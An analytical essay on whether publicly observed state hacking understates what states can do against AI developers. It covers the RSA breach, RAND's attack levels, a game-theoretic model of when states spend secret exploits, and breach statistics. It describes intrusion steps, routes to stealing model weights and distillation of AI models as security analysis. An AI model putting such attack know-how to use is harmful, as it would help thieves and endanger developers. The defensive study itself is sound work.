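# Easy routes, weak partners and the hidden capabilities of state hackers: what observed break-ins tell AI developers

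## Why observed break-ins may understate what states can do

When investigators reconstruct a break-in that they blame on a state, they often find that it began with a deceptive email, a stolen password or a server that its owner had not updated. State hackers may still be much more capable than criminals. An agency that can get in with an email has little reason to use anything more advanced, and its most advanced tools become much less useful once a defender finds them. Known break-ins may therefore show only what was enough against those particular victims, and may not show what the same agency could do to a well-guarded company that it badly wanted to steal from.

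Leading AI developers have reason to ask whether observed break-ins understate what states can do. OpenAI and Anthropic now recruit from US intelligence to defend themselves against foreign spies, as Constantin reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026).

### What there is to steal

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the outputs are good. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, examined the theft of these weights. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense and doesn't have to gather the data or do the research behind the design.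 The thief still needs computers to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which is how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

Once a model's weights are stolen, the developer can no longer monitor or restrict what the thief does with the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the theft of research know-how. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, whereas know-how is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to build their own model.

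There is evidence that foreign companies, at least, want what these models can do. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese firms of distilling American models since at least late 2024. Distillation means asking a model questions, in this case millions of them, and training another model on the answers. The agencies thought that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Distillation produces an imitation of the model without obtaining its weights, but it requires no break-in. The campaigns are therefore also evidence that these companies are ready to use an easy route while one is available.

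### One intrusion from start to finish

In March 2011 intruders stole from RSA, an American security company that sold SecurID, a token its customers' employees used as a second proof of identity when they logged in. Wanner (2011), in *RSA/EMC*, summarised the account that Uri Rivner, a security executive at RSA's parent company, gave soon afterwards. The intruders chose employees of no special prominence, probably found them through social networking sites, and emailed them a spreadsheet, which one employee opened. This was social engineering, which means deceiving a person into giving access, whether by email, by telephone or under a false identity. It gave the intruders initial access, which is an outsider's first entry into an organisation.

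According to Virus Bulletin's *RSA gives insight into anatomy of attack on its systems* (2011), the spreadsheet apparently held recruitment plans for 2011. It also carried an exploit, which is code or a technique that turns a software flaw into access. The exploit used a zero-day in Adobe's Flash Player, meaning a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has published a repair (a patch). The security company F-Secure pointed out that RSA could not have protected itself by updating its software.

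The intruders used the exploit to install Poison Ivy, a program that connected back to their server and gave them full control of the workstation, including every network drive its user could open. Poison Ivy is an example of an implant, which is software or hardware that an intruder leaves in a system to keep secret access. From that workstation, the intruders gained higher privileges and moved on to more valuable machines. They packed the data they wanted into password-protected archives and sent these to a hacked server outside the company. After collecting the archives, they deleted them from that server to remove the traces.

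RSA had to recall the cryptographic keys behind SecurID. SiliconANGLE (2011) put the cost of the recall and extra monitoring at $66 million, and named the defence contractors Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and L-3 Communications among the affected customers. WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* attributes the theft to Chinese spies. The theft put anyone who relied on SecurID at risk of a supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker reaches a target by first breaking into a supplier, service or software that the target trusts.

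F-Secure asked whether this was an advanced attack, and the answer is mixed. The email was simple and the implant ordinary, but the exploit was a zero-day. An analyst could correctly classify the case under either deceptive emails or secret flaws, so tallies of how intruders get in need careful reading. A thief of model weights could follow the same steps but might struggle with the last one, copying out the data. Frontier weights fill terabytes, and RAND notes that their size makes copying easier to detect or prevent.

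### The view from the NSA's hacking unit

Few people who run such operations for a state describe them in public. Joyce (2016) did so in *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, a conference talk he gave as chief of Tailored Access Operations, the unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that breaks into foreign networks. He said that many people wrongly think states rely on zero-days. Persistence and focus are enough to get into big corporate networks, he said, because routes other than zero-days are "easier, less risky, and quite often more productive", as quoted by Good Morning America.

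Joyce gave everyday examples. Motherboard reported that he mentioned employees' home laptops, on which their children had downloaded games the night before, and said that an intruder can simply wait until a company gives a vendor remote access to fix troublesome software. The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* adds unpatched known flaws, administrators' passwords left in scripts, and heating controllers that share a connection with the main network. Joyce also said that NSA testers sometimes returned to a network two years after reporting its weaknesses and found them still there.

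This is good evidence about what usually works, but weaker evidence about what the NSA could do when the usual methods failed. Joyce was advising defenders and had no reason to reveal his best tools. Fortune (2016) noted that he left out packet injection, his unit's technique of slipping forged code into ordinary internet traffic. He said that the agency held very few zero-days, which his audience could not check. He was also talking about large corporate networks. By contrast, the Stuxnet attack sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant, in what many believe was a joint American and Israeli operation, and used four zero-days, according to Good Morning America.

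Joyce's ranking of routes by ease and risk also reflects the conditions of 2016, which have since changed. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in internal testing, across every major operating system and web browser. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described attackers, from state services to lone individuals, who use AI to automate each step of an intrusion. For a state with a model like Mythos Preview, finding a zero-day might take as little effort as sending a deceptive email. Defenders can use the same models to find and patch the flaws first, so it is hard to say which side gains.

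### RAND's scale of attacks and defences

To discuss what a developer must withstand, RAND sorted attacking operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The table's figures for people, time and money are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

| Operation | People and time | Budget | What the attackers start with | RAND's examples | Matching defence |
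|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random | SL1 can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal tools and servers, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
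| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access to sensitive resources | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
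| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states prize most | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them |

The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but even they rarely run OC5 operations. RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

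The levels describe operations, and one agency can work at several of them. RAND's examples of OC2 include capable groups attacking a low-priority target. RAND also defines each level to include the capacities of all those below it, so a team with a billion dollars can still send a deceptive email. A simple method therefore shows only the minimum its users are capable of. Of the 38 methods RAND lists for stealing weights, though, its expert panel judged eight to be probably out of reach at OC1 to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5. An investigator who found one of those eight would have grounds to suspect a state.

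### What a list of detected operations leaves out

States may use advanced methods more often than observed break-ins suggest. RAND warned that an analysis based only on detected operations "would systematically underestimate the feasibility and frequency of advanced attack vectors", or methods of attack. More skilled hackers are harder to detect, and governments do not publish every operation they discover. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

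Suppose a state runs 90 simple operations and 10 advanced ones in a year, and defenders detect half of the simple ones but only one in ten of the advanced ones. They will know of 45 simple operations and one advanced one, so advanced operations will appear to make up about 2 percent of the total when they really make up 10 percent. But if the state had run no advanced operations, defenders would have detected the same 45 simple ones, a nearly identical record. When advanced operations are harder to detect, defenders can't tell from the detected cases alone whether a state runs many of them or few.

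It seems hard to dispute that observed break-ins understate what states can do, but estimates of how much rest largely on the word of people who cannot show their evidence. RAND makes a related claim, that most advanced intruders persist for years before discovery, and supports it with a 2017 study of zero-days and their exploits. That study concerns how long a flaw stays secret, which is different from how long an intruder stays in a network.

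RAND had another objection to judging states by what an attack appears to cost. An agency that maintains a collection of exploits has already paid for them and can use one several times. If an exploit for the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, the added cost of each operation is much lower, so a target worth less than $500,000 may still justify using it. However, each use carries some risk of exposing a tool that other operations need.

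### Three claims that need separate evidence

The argument that states' most serious capabilities are still hidden combines three separate claims: attackers prefer easy routes, states hold unseen capabilities in reserve, and a state would use that reserve against an AI developer. Knowing whether one claim is true does not settle whether the others are.

Testimony like Joyce's supports the claim that state hackers prefer easy routes, and investigators can test that claim case by case. The preference would explain why any better tools held in reserve stay out of sight. It does not prove that such a reserve exists, though people sometimes treat it as proof. A group that had only deceptive emails would leave the same traces as a group that was saving its better tools.

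Evidence of a reserve has to come from elsewhere, for instance from leaked tools, exploits that defenders found long after someone wrote them, or the few advanced operations that investigators have exposed. Sources so far disagree about how many zero-days states hold. Joyce said that the NSA had very few. RAND designed SL4 against attackers with large numbers of them, but reported that its experts differed widely over how feasible access on that scale is. A reserve may also include implants already in place or a recruited employee. One state's reserve is also poor evidence of what another state has.

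Whether a state would use its reserve of hacking tools on an AI developer depends on how much it wants the weights, what else it is saving the tools for, and whether easier methods would work, as they might at present. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that places both companies at or just below SL3, short of the level that RAND designed against standard state operations. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic put state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards and said that no other frontier developer could stop them either. As long as easier methods work, a state with a large reserve might steal from either company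 in much the same way as a state with a small one.

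## Models of when a state spends a secret capability

A state that holds a secret exploit has to decide which targets justify the risk of losing it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a small mathematical model of that decision and compares the decision to running a double agent. The agent's most important lie may be worth saving for a critical moment, but if the handlers wait too long, the enemy may discover the agent first.

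The model covers anything that lets a state exploit a weakness in a particular target's computers. That could be one zero-day, several zero-days combined, a recruited insider or a social engineering scheme, so the model applies to most of what a state might keep in reserve.

### The choice between using and waiting

The model divides time into periods, for instance years, and uses five quantities:

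- **S (stealth)** is the chance that the capability will still work next year if the state uses it now.
- **P (persistence)** is the chance that it will still work next year if the state leaves it alone.
- **s (stakes)** is what the state would gain by using it now. The state knows this year's stakes. It also knows how often high and low stakes come up, but not when they will.
- **w (discount)** is how much a gain next year counts today. With w = 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.
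- **V (value)** is what the capability is worth to its owner on average, counting this year and all later ones.

If the state uses the capability, it gains s immediately and has a chance S of still having a working capability next year. That chance is worth wSV today, so using the capability is worth s + wSV in total. If the state waits, it gains nothing this year but keeps the capability with probability P, which is worth wPV. Using it is the better choice when

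s + wSV > wPV, or equivalently s > w(P − S)V.

The right-hand side is the threshold, T. P − S is how much using the capability raises the risk of losing it, so T is the future value the state puts at risk by acting now. The state should act if this year's stakes are higher than T.

V also depends on the threshold, because a state that acts only on big occasions gains more each time but acts less often. Axelrod and Iliev write this as

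V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + Pr(s < T) × wPV,

where G(T) is the average gain on the occasions when the state acts. They looked for the best threshold by calculating V for several candidates, and the formula for T agrees with their results.

### Two capabilities compared

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and w = 0.9. The state then acts in a fraction 1 − T of years and gains (1 + T)/2 on average when it does. The equation for V simplifies to V(1 − wS) = (1 + T²)/2. Solving this together with T = w(P − S)V gives T and V.

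An exploit for a common office program might have P = 0.8 and S = 0.3. Its value would then be about 0.77 and its threshold about 0.34, so the state should use it in roughly two years out of three for as long as it works. An implant hidden in a company's network equipment might have P = 0.95 and S = 0.1, because defenders are unlikely to find it while it is idle but will probably find it once it starts sending data out. Its value would be about 0.71 and its threshold about 0.55, so the state should use it in fewer than half of the years.

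The state is more reluctant to use the implant than the office exploit because it has more to lose. Using the exploit lowers the exploit's chance of surviving the year from 80 percent to 30 percent, a loss of 50 points, while using the implant lowers the implant's chance from 95 percent to 10 percent, a loss of 85 points. The implant is worth slightly less than the exploit overall, so a state's reluctance to use a tool doesn't show that the tool is one of its most valuable.

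### Rare high stakes make states patient

Even with a threshold of 0.55, the state would not keep much in reserve. It would use the implant almost every other year, because high stakes are common when every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Axelrod and Iliev argue that in international affairs, the most important events matter far more than typical ones. They illustrate this with a die whose rolls of 1 to 6 are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. For a capability with P = 1 and S = 0.5, the owner should wait for a roll of 4 or higher with an ordinary die, but for a 5 or 6 with the doubling values.

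More lopsided stakes could lead a state to hold a real reserve. Suppose the stakes are 1 in nine years out of ten and 100 in the remaining year. The threshold for using the network implant is then about 35, and for the office exploit about 14, so the state should use neither in an ordinary year. An observer who watched only ordinary years would see neither. The implant has about a 69 percent chance of lasting until a high-stakes year, and the office exploit about 36 percent, so a patient state would lose many of its secret tools without ever using them.

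A criminal who sells stolen card numbers, by contrast, earns about the same each year. When stakes are constant, the best policy is to use a capability immediately and for as long as it works. Criminals' readiness to use everything they have is therefore a poor guide to how states behave.

Axelrod and Iliev don't model a choice between several ways in, but s can stand for what the secret capability adds over the next-best method. If a stolen password would get the state the same files, a secret exploit adds almost nothing, however valuable the files are. The easy routes that Joyce described would therefore keep s low, and better basic security could raise s above the state's threshold.

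Axelrod and Iliev end by warning that defenders would be mistaken to judge their own vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate. This warning matters most to an AI developer if states have so far treated its models as ordinary targets but may later treat them as exceptional ones.

### How well the model fits real cases

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four cases, including Stuxnet. If each of Stuxnet's four zero-days independently had a 90 percent chance of staying secret for a year, there was only a 66 percent chance that all four would. The attackers therefore had reason to hurry. Stuxnet was also stealthy and went undetected for 17 months. Low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favour early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early. The Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco had poor stealth, and its code contained mistakes that suggest haste.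 Axelrod and Iliev explain this attack by the stakes, since Iran presumably felt it had to show that it was not passive after Stuxnet.

Axelrod and Iliev found the Chinese army's everyday espionage harder to explain. Alert targets often discovered it and the stakes weren't especially high, which were both reasons to wait. They suggested that China may have expected its tools to go out of date soon, or expected some victims to take years to notice anything. Their last case was China's decision to cut off exports of rare-earth metals in 2010, during a dispute with Japan. Importers responded by investing in production elsewhere. China could have kept that leverage for years but could use it only once, so Axelrod and Iliev concluded from their model that it had acted too soon.

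These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because Axelrod and Iliev didn't measure S or P for any of them and inferred rough values partly from what the state did. If a state acts early, they can attribute that to low persistence, good stealth or high stakes, and if none of those fits, they can say the state made a mistake. It is hard to think of an operation that would count against the model. *Operational decision-making for cyber operations* compares four models, including a surprise model and the Black-Scholes formula that traders use to price options, and finds drawbacks in each. It also notes how little formal work has been published on these decisions. Axelrod and Iliev's model is useful for checking whether an argument about hidden reserves is consistent, but not for working out how patient a particular state is.

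### The case for using capabilities before they expire

Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons' power to do harm is more temporary than that of other weapons. How long one lasts depends on the flaw it exploits, the access it needs and what it does on arrival, as well as on the attacker and the defender. In *How Much Does a Cyber Weapon Cost?*, Smeets adds that a patch can make a cyberweapon useless overnight, whereas a conventional weapon loses its effectiveness gradually. A state therefore needs to keep producing cyberweapons so that the next is ready when the last one fails.

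*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that this pressures attackers to use their capabilities while they still work. If so, large hidden reserves might be rare, because states would keep using them up.

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, this argument describes the case where P is low. Suppose researchers begin searching the office program from the earlier example much more thoroughly, and the exploit's persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while its stealth stays at 0.3. The threshold drops from about 0.34 to about 0.06, and the state should now use the exploit in 94 percent of years. If P fell to S, waiting would do nothing to preserve the exploit, and the threshold would be zero. People who expect states to be patient and people who expect them to hurry may therefore be assuming different values of P. Axelrod and Iliev thought P was close to 1 for flaws in the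 Chrome and Firefox browsers, because only 3 to 5 percent of them had been independently rediscovered over three years.

In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets suggests that the short life of cyberweapons may explain why states deploy them less than espionage tools. He doesn't conclude that states use everything at once. He also argues that this short life benefits great powers, which makes sense if only a rich state can afford to keep replacing the weapons it loses.

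AI may be lowering P for zero-days generally. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box* predicts that companies and governments using models like Claude Mythos will find and patch zero-days that states have kept secret for years. Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing market in zero-days to have a similar effect, because as people put more effort into finding flaws, each exploit stays secret for less time and its owner should use it sooner. A state that believed the prediction about AI would have a reason to use some of its zero-days now.

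But Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that the new models have sped up the discovery of flaws more than their repair. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a survey in which only 15 percent of organisations running industrial equipment installed patches at least monthly. An AI developer can presumably patch its laptops faster than a power company can patch a turbine controller, so the same exploit may stop working much sooner against the developer.

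Lohn also suggests that AI might let attackers build capabilities when they need them instead of keeping a store. A state's reserve would then consist mostly of models, computers and skilled staff. It would lose little by exposing any one exploit because it could build another, so its threshold for using one would be low even if that exploit could have stayed secret for years. How patiently states behaved ten years ago may therefore be weak evidence of how they behave now.

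### What one more use costs

The model makes it easier to assess RAND's objection to judging an attack by its development cost. Its rule for using a capability leaves out the money already spent building it. The state only has to consider what it might lose later by using the capability now.

If using an exploit that would cost $500,000 to replace lowers its chance of surviving the year from 95 percent to 90 percent, the expected loss is 5 percent of $500,000, or $25,000. If a watchful victim lowers that chance to 10 percent instead, the expected loss is $425,000. RAND's objection therefore holds only where using a capability rarely exposes it. Axelrod and Iliev expected stealth to be lower against well-protected targets, and those are the targets for which a state would most need its reserve.

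A state may still be able to use a tool elsewhere after one victim notices something wrong, because each step in countering it takes time. Hall and Rowe list the steps in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*. The victim must detect the attack, find the flaw behind it and take the attacker's code apart to learn how to recognise it. Someone must then write a patch and install it.

In *Oft-Neglected Cost Drivers of Cyber Weapons*, Lin gives a reason to expect higher costs. He argues that almost all the cost of a cyberweapon lies in research and development, and that attackers have to fit each weapon closely to its target. A very small change in the target's configuration can make the weapon useless, and two almost identical targets may need different weapons. The state therefore can't spread the cost over as many targets as it could with a conventional weapon. Lin was writing about military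 attacks, and an exploit for a popular browser surely transfers more easily than code that has to wreck one particular factory. Stealing model weights would probably take both widely usable and specially built tools. A state could get in with an exploit that works on many companies, but might have to develop a new way around a particular developer's controls on its weights.

Axelrod and Iliev also treat each capability as if losing it had no effect on the others. Smeets points out that cyberweapons often share exploits and other parts, and that researchers have linked Stuxnet to several espionage tools. A defender who finds one tool may therefore learn how to find others. In the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, he added that if Iranian centrifuges started failing again, the engineers would immediately suspect a cyberattack. Even an attacker with entirely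 new code would have lost the surprise. When exposing one tool endangers others, the state should wait for higher stakes than the formula implies.

### What silence tells us

The model shows how a state could sensibly keep a hidden reserve of capabilities. We need to use probability to judge whether the absence of detected advanced operations tells us anything about such a reserve.

Suppose that you think there is a 50 percent chance that a certain state has a reserve. If it does, it uses the reserve against ten hard targets, and each time there is a 5 percent chance that the public finds out. The chance that all ten uses stay secret is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. If the state has no reserve, there is nothing to find, and silence is certain. After hearing nothing, your estimate should therefore be

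(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.37.

Ten undetected operations have moved you only from 50 percent to 37 percent. If the state would have used its reserve just twice, the chance of silence is about 0.90 and your estimate falls only to 47 percent. The result changes a great deal with the chance of detection:

| Uses, if the state has a reserve | 5% chance of detection per use | 20% chance | 50% chance |
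|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 47% | 39% | 20% |
| Ten | 37% | 10% | 0.1% |

*Chance that the state has a reserve, after no detections and starting from 50%.*

So silence is stronger evidence when uses are more numerous and easier to detect, but nobody outside the state knows how numerous or detectable they are. The comments of RAND's experts on unpublicised state attacks give some support to a low figure for public detection, but not to 5 percent in particular. Those experts may also have known of attacks that the public didn't.

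The calculation also assumes that the chance of detecting each use is independent of the others. In practice, defenders may know how to look for a tool or may not know it exists. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they know how to look and catch half of all uses, and a 90 percent chance that they catch none. The average chance of detection is still 5 percent per use, but the chance that ten uses all go unnoticed rises from 60 percent to 90 percent. Your estimate then falls only to 47 percent, as it would after two independent uses.

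The result also depends on the starting estimate. With the original numbers, someone who began at 90 percent would end at 84 percent, and someone who began at 10 percent would end at 6 percent. Two people who disagreed about the reserve beforehand would still disagree after years of silence, even if both reasoned well.

The 5 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a state is saving its tools. Suppose that an exploit has a persistence of 0.95 and that using it adds only the risk of detection, which is 5 percent. Its stealth is then about 0.90. If the stakes are again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the threshold is only about 0.12, so the state should use the exploit in 88 percent of years. A state with a tool that hard to detect has little reason to save it unless high stakes are very rare.

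Anyone who argues both that states can break in unseen and that they hold back for fear of exposure should therefore explain how both can be true of the same tool. One possible answer is that victims find the tools and patch the flaws but say nothing in public. Victims would then often detect the tools, while the public would hear almost nothing about them.

Silence still isn't evidence that a reserve exists, because a state with a reserve can't produce silence more often than a state without one, which produces it every time. If the state never uses its reserve, or if nobody could ever detect its use, your estimate stays at 50 percent, and no choice of numbers in this calculation would raise it above that.

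## What breach statistics count and what they miss

Public silence is weak evidence about a state's hidden capabilities, so this section turns to the break-ins that somebody noticed. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, carried out in 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools data on more than 22,000 breaches from 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, investigated some of these itself and took the rest from public disclosures and almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers.

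Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised party definitely obtained data, while Mandiant counts its investigations of targeted attacks whether or not the intruders took anything. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40 percent of those investigations.

### How intruders first got in

| First step | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases | Verizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 32% | 6% | 31% |
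| Deception in a live conversation, usually by telephone | 11% | 23% | 6% |
| Deceptive email or other message | 6% | 15% | 16% |
| Stolen passwords or other credentials | 9% | 16% | 13% |
| Access through another organisation | 5% | 17% | Counted separately |
| Access that another group of hackers had already gained | 10% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Insiders | 6% | 14% | Left out |

*Mandiant's overall figures cover only cases in which investigators could identify the entry point. The categories match only roughly, and the table omits some smaller ones.*

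Exploited flaws lead both overall lists, contrary to the common story that most break-ins start with an employee who falls for a deceptive email. Mandiant has put exploits first for six years running, while email phishing fell from 22 percent of its cases in 2022 to 6 percent in 2025. In Verizon's data, exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials this year for the first time in the report's 19 years, according to *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Stolen credentials fell from 22 to 13 percent, but the figure would have been 16 percent if Verizon had not begun to list live deception separately this year.

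Deceived staff still contribute to many breaches. Verizon found that people unintentionally contributed to 62 percent of breaches, and that stolen credentials were involved at some stage in 39 percent. An intruder who enters through a flawed server may still need an administrator's password to get further.

Mandiant also spreads deception over several categories. Most of the insiders in its cases were North Korean IT workers hired under false or stolen identities. Another 8 percent of cases began on the web, such as through malicious advertisements. Adding those two categories to telephone and email deception gives 31 percent, almost as much as exploits. That total overstates deception, since some insiders took bribes and some malicious websites need no deception, but it shows how much the ranking depends on Mandiant's choice of categories.

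The common story that intruders trick people more often than they exploit software flaws fits cloud cases well. These cases involve a victim's rented computing or online services. Telephone and email deception together began 38 percent of them, while exploits began 6 percent. An AI developer that keeps code or weights in the cloud may learn more from these figures than from the overall list.

### What counts as a third party

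Verizon also reports that third parties were involved in 48 percent of breaches, up from 30 percent a year earlier. Mandiant's overall figure for third-party compromise is 5 percent, so Verizon's figure probably doesn't mean that almost half of all intruders came in through a supplier.

Much of the gap comes from different definitions. Mandiant counts cases in which an intruder breaks into one organisation and uses its accounts or systems to reach another, and it counts software tampering separately. Verizon includes breaches in which a vendor loses data it was holding for a customer, or in which an intruder uses a vendor's connection or passwords to enter a customer's network. It also includes any breach that exploited a flaw in a vendor's product. This covers most break-ins through exploited flaws, because most companies run software that somebody else wrote.

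If a company forgets to patch its firewall and an intruder gets in through it, Verizon can count the case towards both the 31 percent and the 48 percent. If nearly all the exploited flaws were in vendors' products, only about 17 of the 48 percentage points would be left for everything else. That estimate is rough because the two percentages have slightly different bases. The distinction matters because an AI developer can install a vendor's patch but can't secure the vendor's network.

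### Known flaws and secret ones

The headline figures of 32 and 31 percent combine easy and difficult ways in. If the vendor published a patch a year ago, an attacker can often use an exploit already in circulation, but a zero-day takes skill or money to obtain.

Verizon's data on patching suggest that known flaws are still a very easy route for attackers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Organisations fully patched only 26 percent of the catalogued flaws that scanners found on their systems in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to do so was 43 days. Verizon also found that about 80 percent of the catalogued flaws that attackers were trying to exploit almost every day dated from before 2024, so the targets had had roughly two years to install a patch.

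In Mandiant's cases, by contrast, the three flaws it encountered most often, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, all seem to have started as zero-days. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before the vendor patched it in April 2025, and six more did so afterwards, so what was a secret capability in March had become an easy route by May. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) put the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out.

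Verizon reports that attackers exploited 29 percent of the catalogued flaws before public disclosure. But this figure and Google's yearly count of zero-days both measure flaws rather than break-ins, and attackers may use one flaw against a single victim or thousands. We therefore can't use either to work out what share of break-ins used a secret flaw.

A zero-day can also be cheap per victim. Mandiant suspects that a criminal group called FIN11 carried out the attacks on Oracle's software, in which the attackers stole documents from many organisations and then demanded money. The attackers spread the cost of one exploit over all these victims. This fits Axelrod and Iliev's prediction that an owner whose stakes stay the same over time will use a capability at once. It also means that the use of a zero-day is not in itself a sign of a state attacker.

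Investigators mostly blame ordinary failures. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) found that misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage "materially enabled" more than 90 percent of the intrusions it studied. The company has an interest in this finding because it sells security products. The test is also loose, since an investigator can find some gap in almost any network after a break-in, and even an intruder with a zero-day benefits from poor monitoring.

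### Espionage within the totals

Neither overall list separates spies from criminals. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that 88 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data had a financial motive and 13 percent had an espionage motive, with some having both. The list of entry points therefore mostly describes crime.

The breakdown by industry gives a hint about how spies differ. These figures come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026):

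| Industry | Breaches with an espionage motive | Breaches that began with an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2% | 20% |
| Finance and insurance | 3% | 22% |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 38% |
| Retail | 19% | 42% |
| Education | 21% | 34% |
| Public administration | 33% | 40% |

Among the six industries compared, those with more espionage also tend to have more break-ins through exploited flaws. This may be because spies rely on exploits more than criminals do. However, Verizon now collects data in bulk from large public espionage campaigns, and one campaign that used a single flaw against hundreds of organisations would raise both the espionage and the exploit figures. Six industries are also too few to establish much.

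Bulk collection may also explain why Verizon attributes only 3 percent of breaches in Northern America to espionage, although American companies and agencies are surely among the main targets of foreign spies. The share is probably low mostly because Verizon can find many American cases of ransomware, which is software that criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays.

Mandiant counts motives by group rather than by case. Of the 288 groups it encountered in 2025, 16 percent were spies, 41 percent wanted money and 37 percent had motives it couldn't determine. If all the unknown groups were spies, the espionage share would be 53 percent. Six of the groups that wanted money were raising it for the North Korean government, so the financial category includes some state hackers. It may also include state operations that investigators mistook for crime.

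### How a break-in gets into the figures

Breach statistics include only the break-ins that somebody notices, and spies have good reason to stay quiet. Criminals often reveal themselves. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, 44 percent of victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers, typically through a ransom demand. In cases without ransomware, only 10 percent of victims heard from the attacker, while 37 percent heard from an outsider such as the police or a security company, and 53 percent found the evidence themselves.

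The victim must then hire an investigator or tell someone who passes the case on. Mandiant's statistics cover only organisations that called in Mandiant, so they miss a company that quietly repairs the damage with its own staff. Verizon acknowledges that its data is more likely to include publicly disclosed breaches and less likely to include classified ones. It also warns that it may overrepresent ransomware, which accounts for 48 percent of the breaches in its data, because so many cases are available.

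These ways of collecting breaches overrepresent victims that have little in common with a leading AI developer. Small and medium-sized businesses account for about a third of the breaches in Verizon's data, and every motive recorded for them was financial. These breaches are good evidence of what criminals do to small firms, but we can learn almost nothing from them about what a state would do to one company it had chosen and was prepared to spend a year attacking.

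In some recorded cases, investigators never learn how the intruder got in. Verizon treats "unknown" as unmeasured and leaves it out of its calculations, and Mandiant does the same with unidentified entry points. This is reasonable if the unknown cases resemble the rest, but they may not. Suppose investigators handle 80 criminal cases and 20 espionage cases, and identify the entry point in 90 percent of the criminal cases and 30 percent of the espionage cases. The list of entry points will then contain 72 criminal cases and six espionage cases. Espionage will make up 20 percent of the investigations but only about 8 percent of the list.

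### When the intruder outlasts the logs

Evidence of how the intruders first got in is probably missing more often in long espionage cases than in other break-ins. Mandiant describes a suspected China-linked espionage group, UNC6201, that placed an implant called BRICKSTORM on network appliances, which can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. The group probably captured valid passwords on the appliances and used them to log in to the systems that manage a company's virtual machines. It then copied whole virtual machines, including some that stored passwords, and read the copies without switching them on, which avoided setting off alarms on them.

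Dwell time, the time between a break-in and its detection, averaged 393 days in BRICKSTORM cases. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days to save money. In an average case, such an organisation would have lost the records of the first 303 days by the time it found the implant. Even a company that kept logs for 360 days would have lost the first month, including the break-in itself. Mandiant says evidence of the entry point probably won't exist in these cases.

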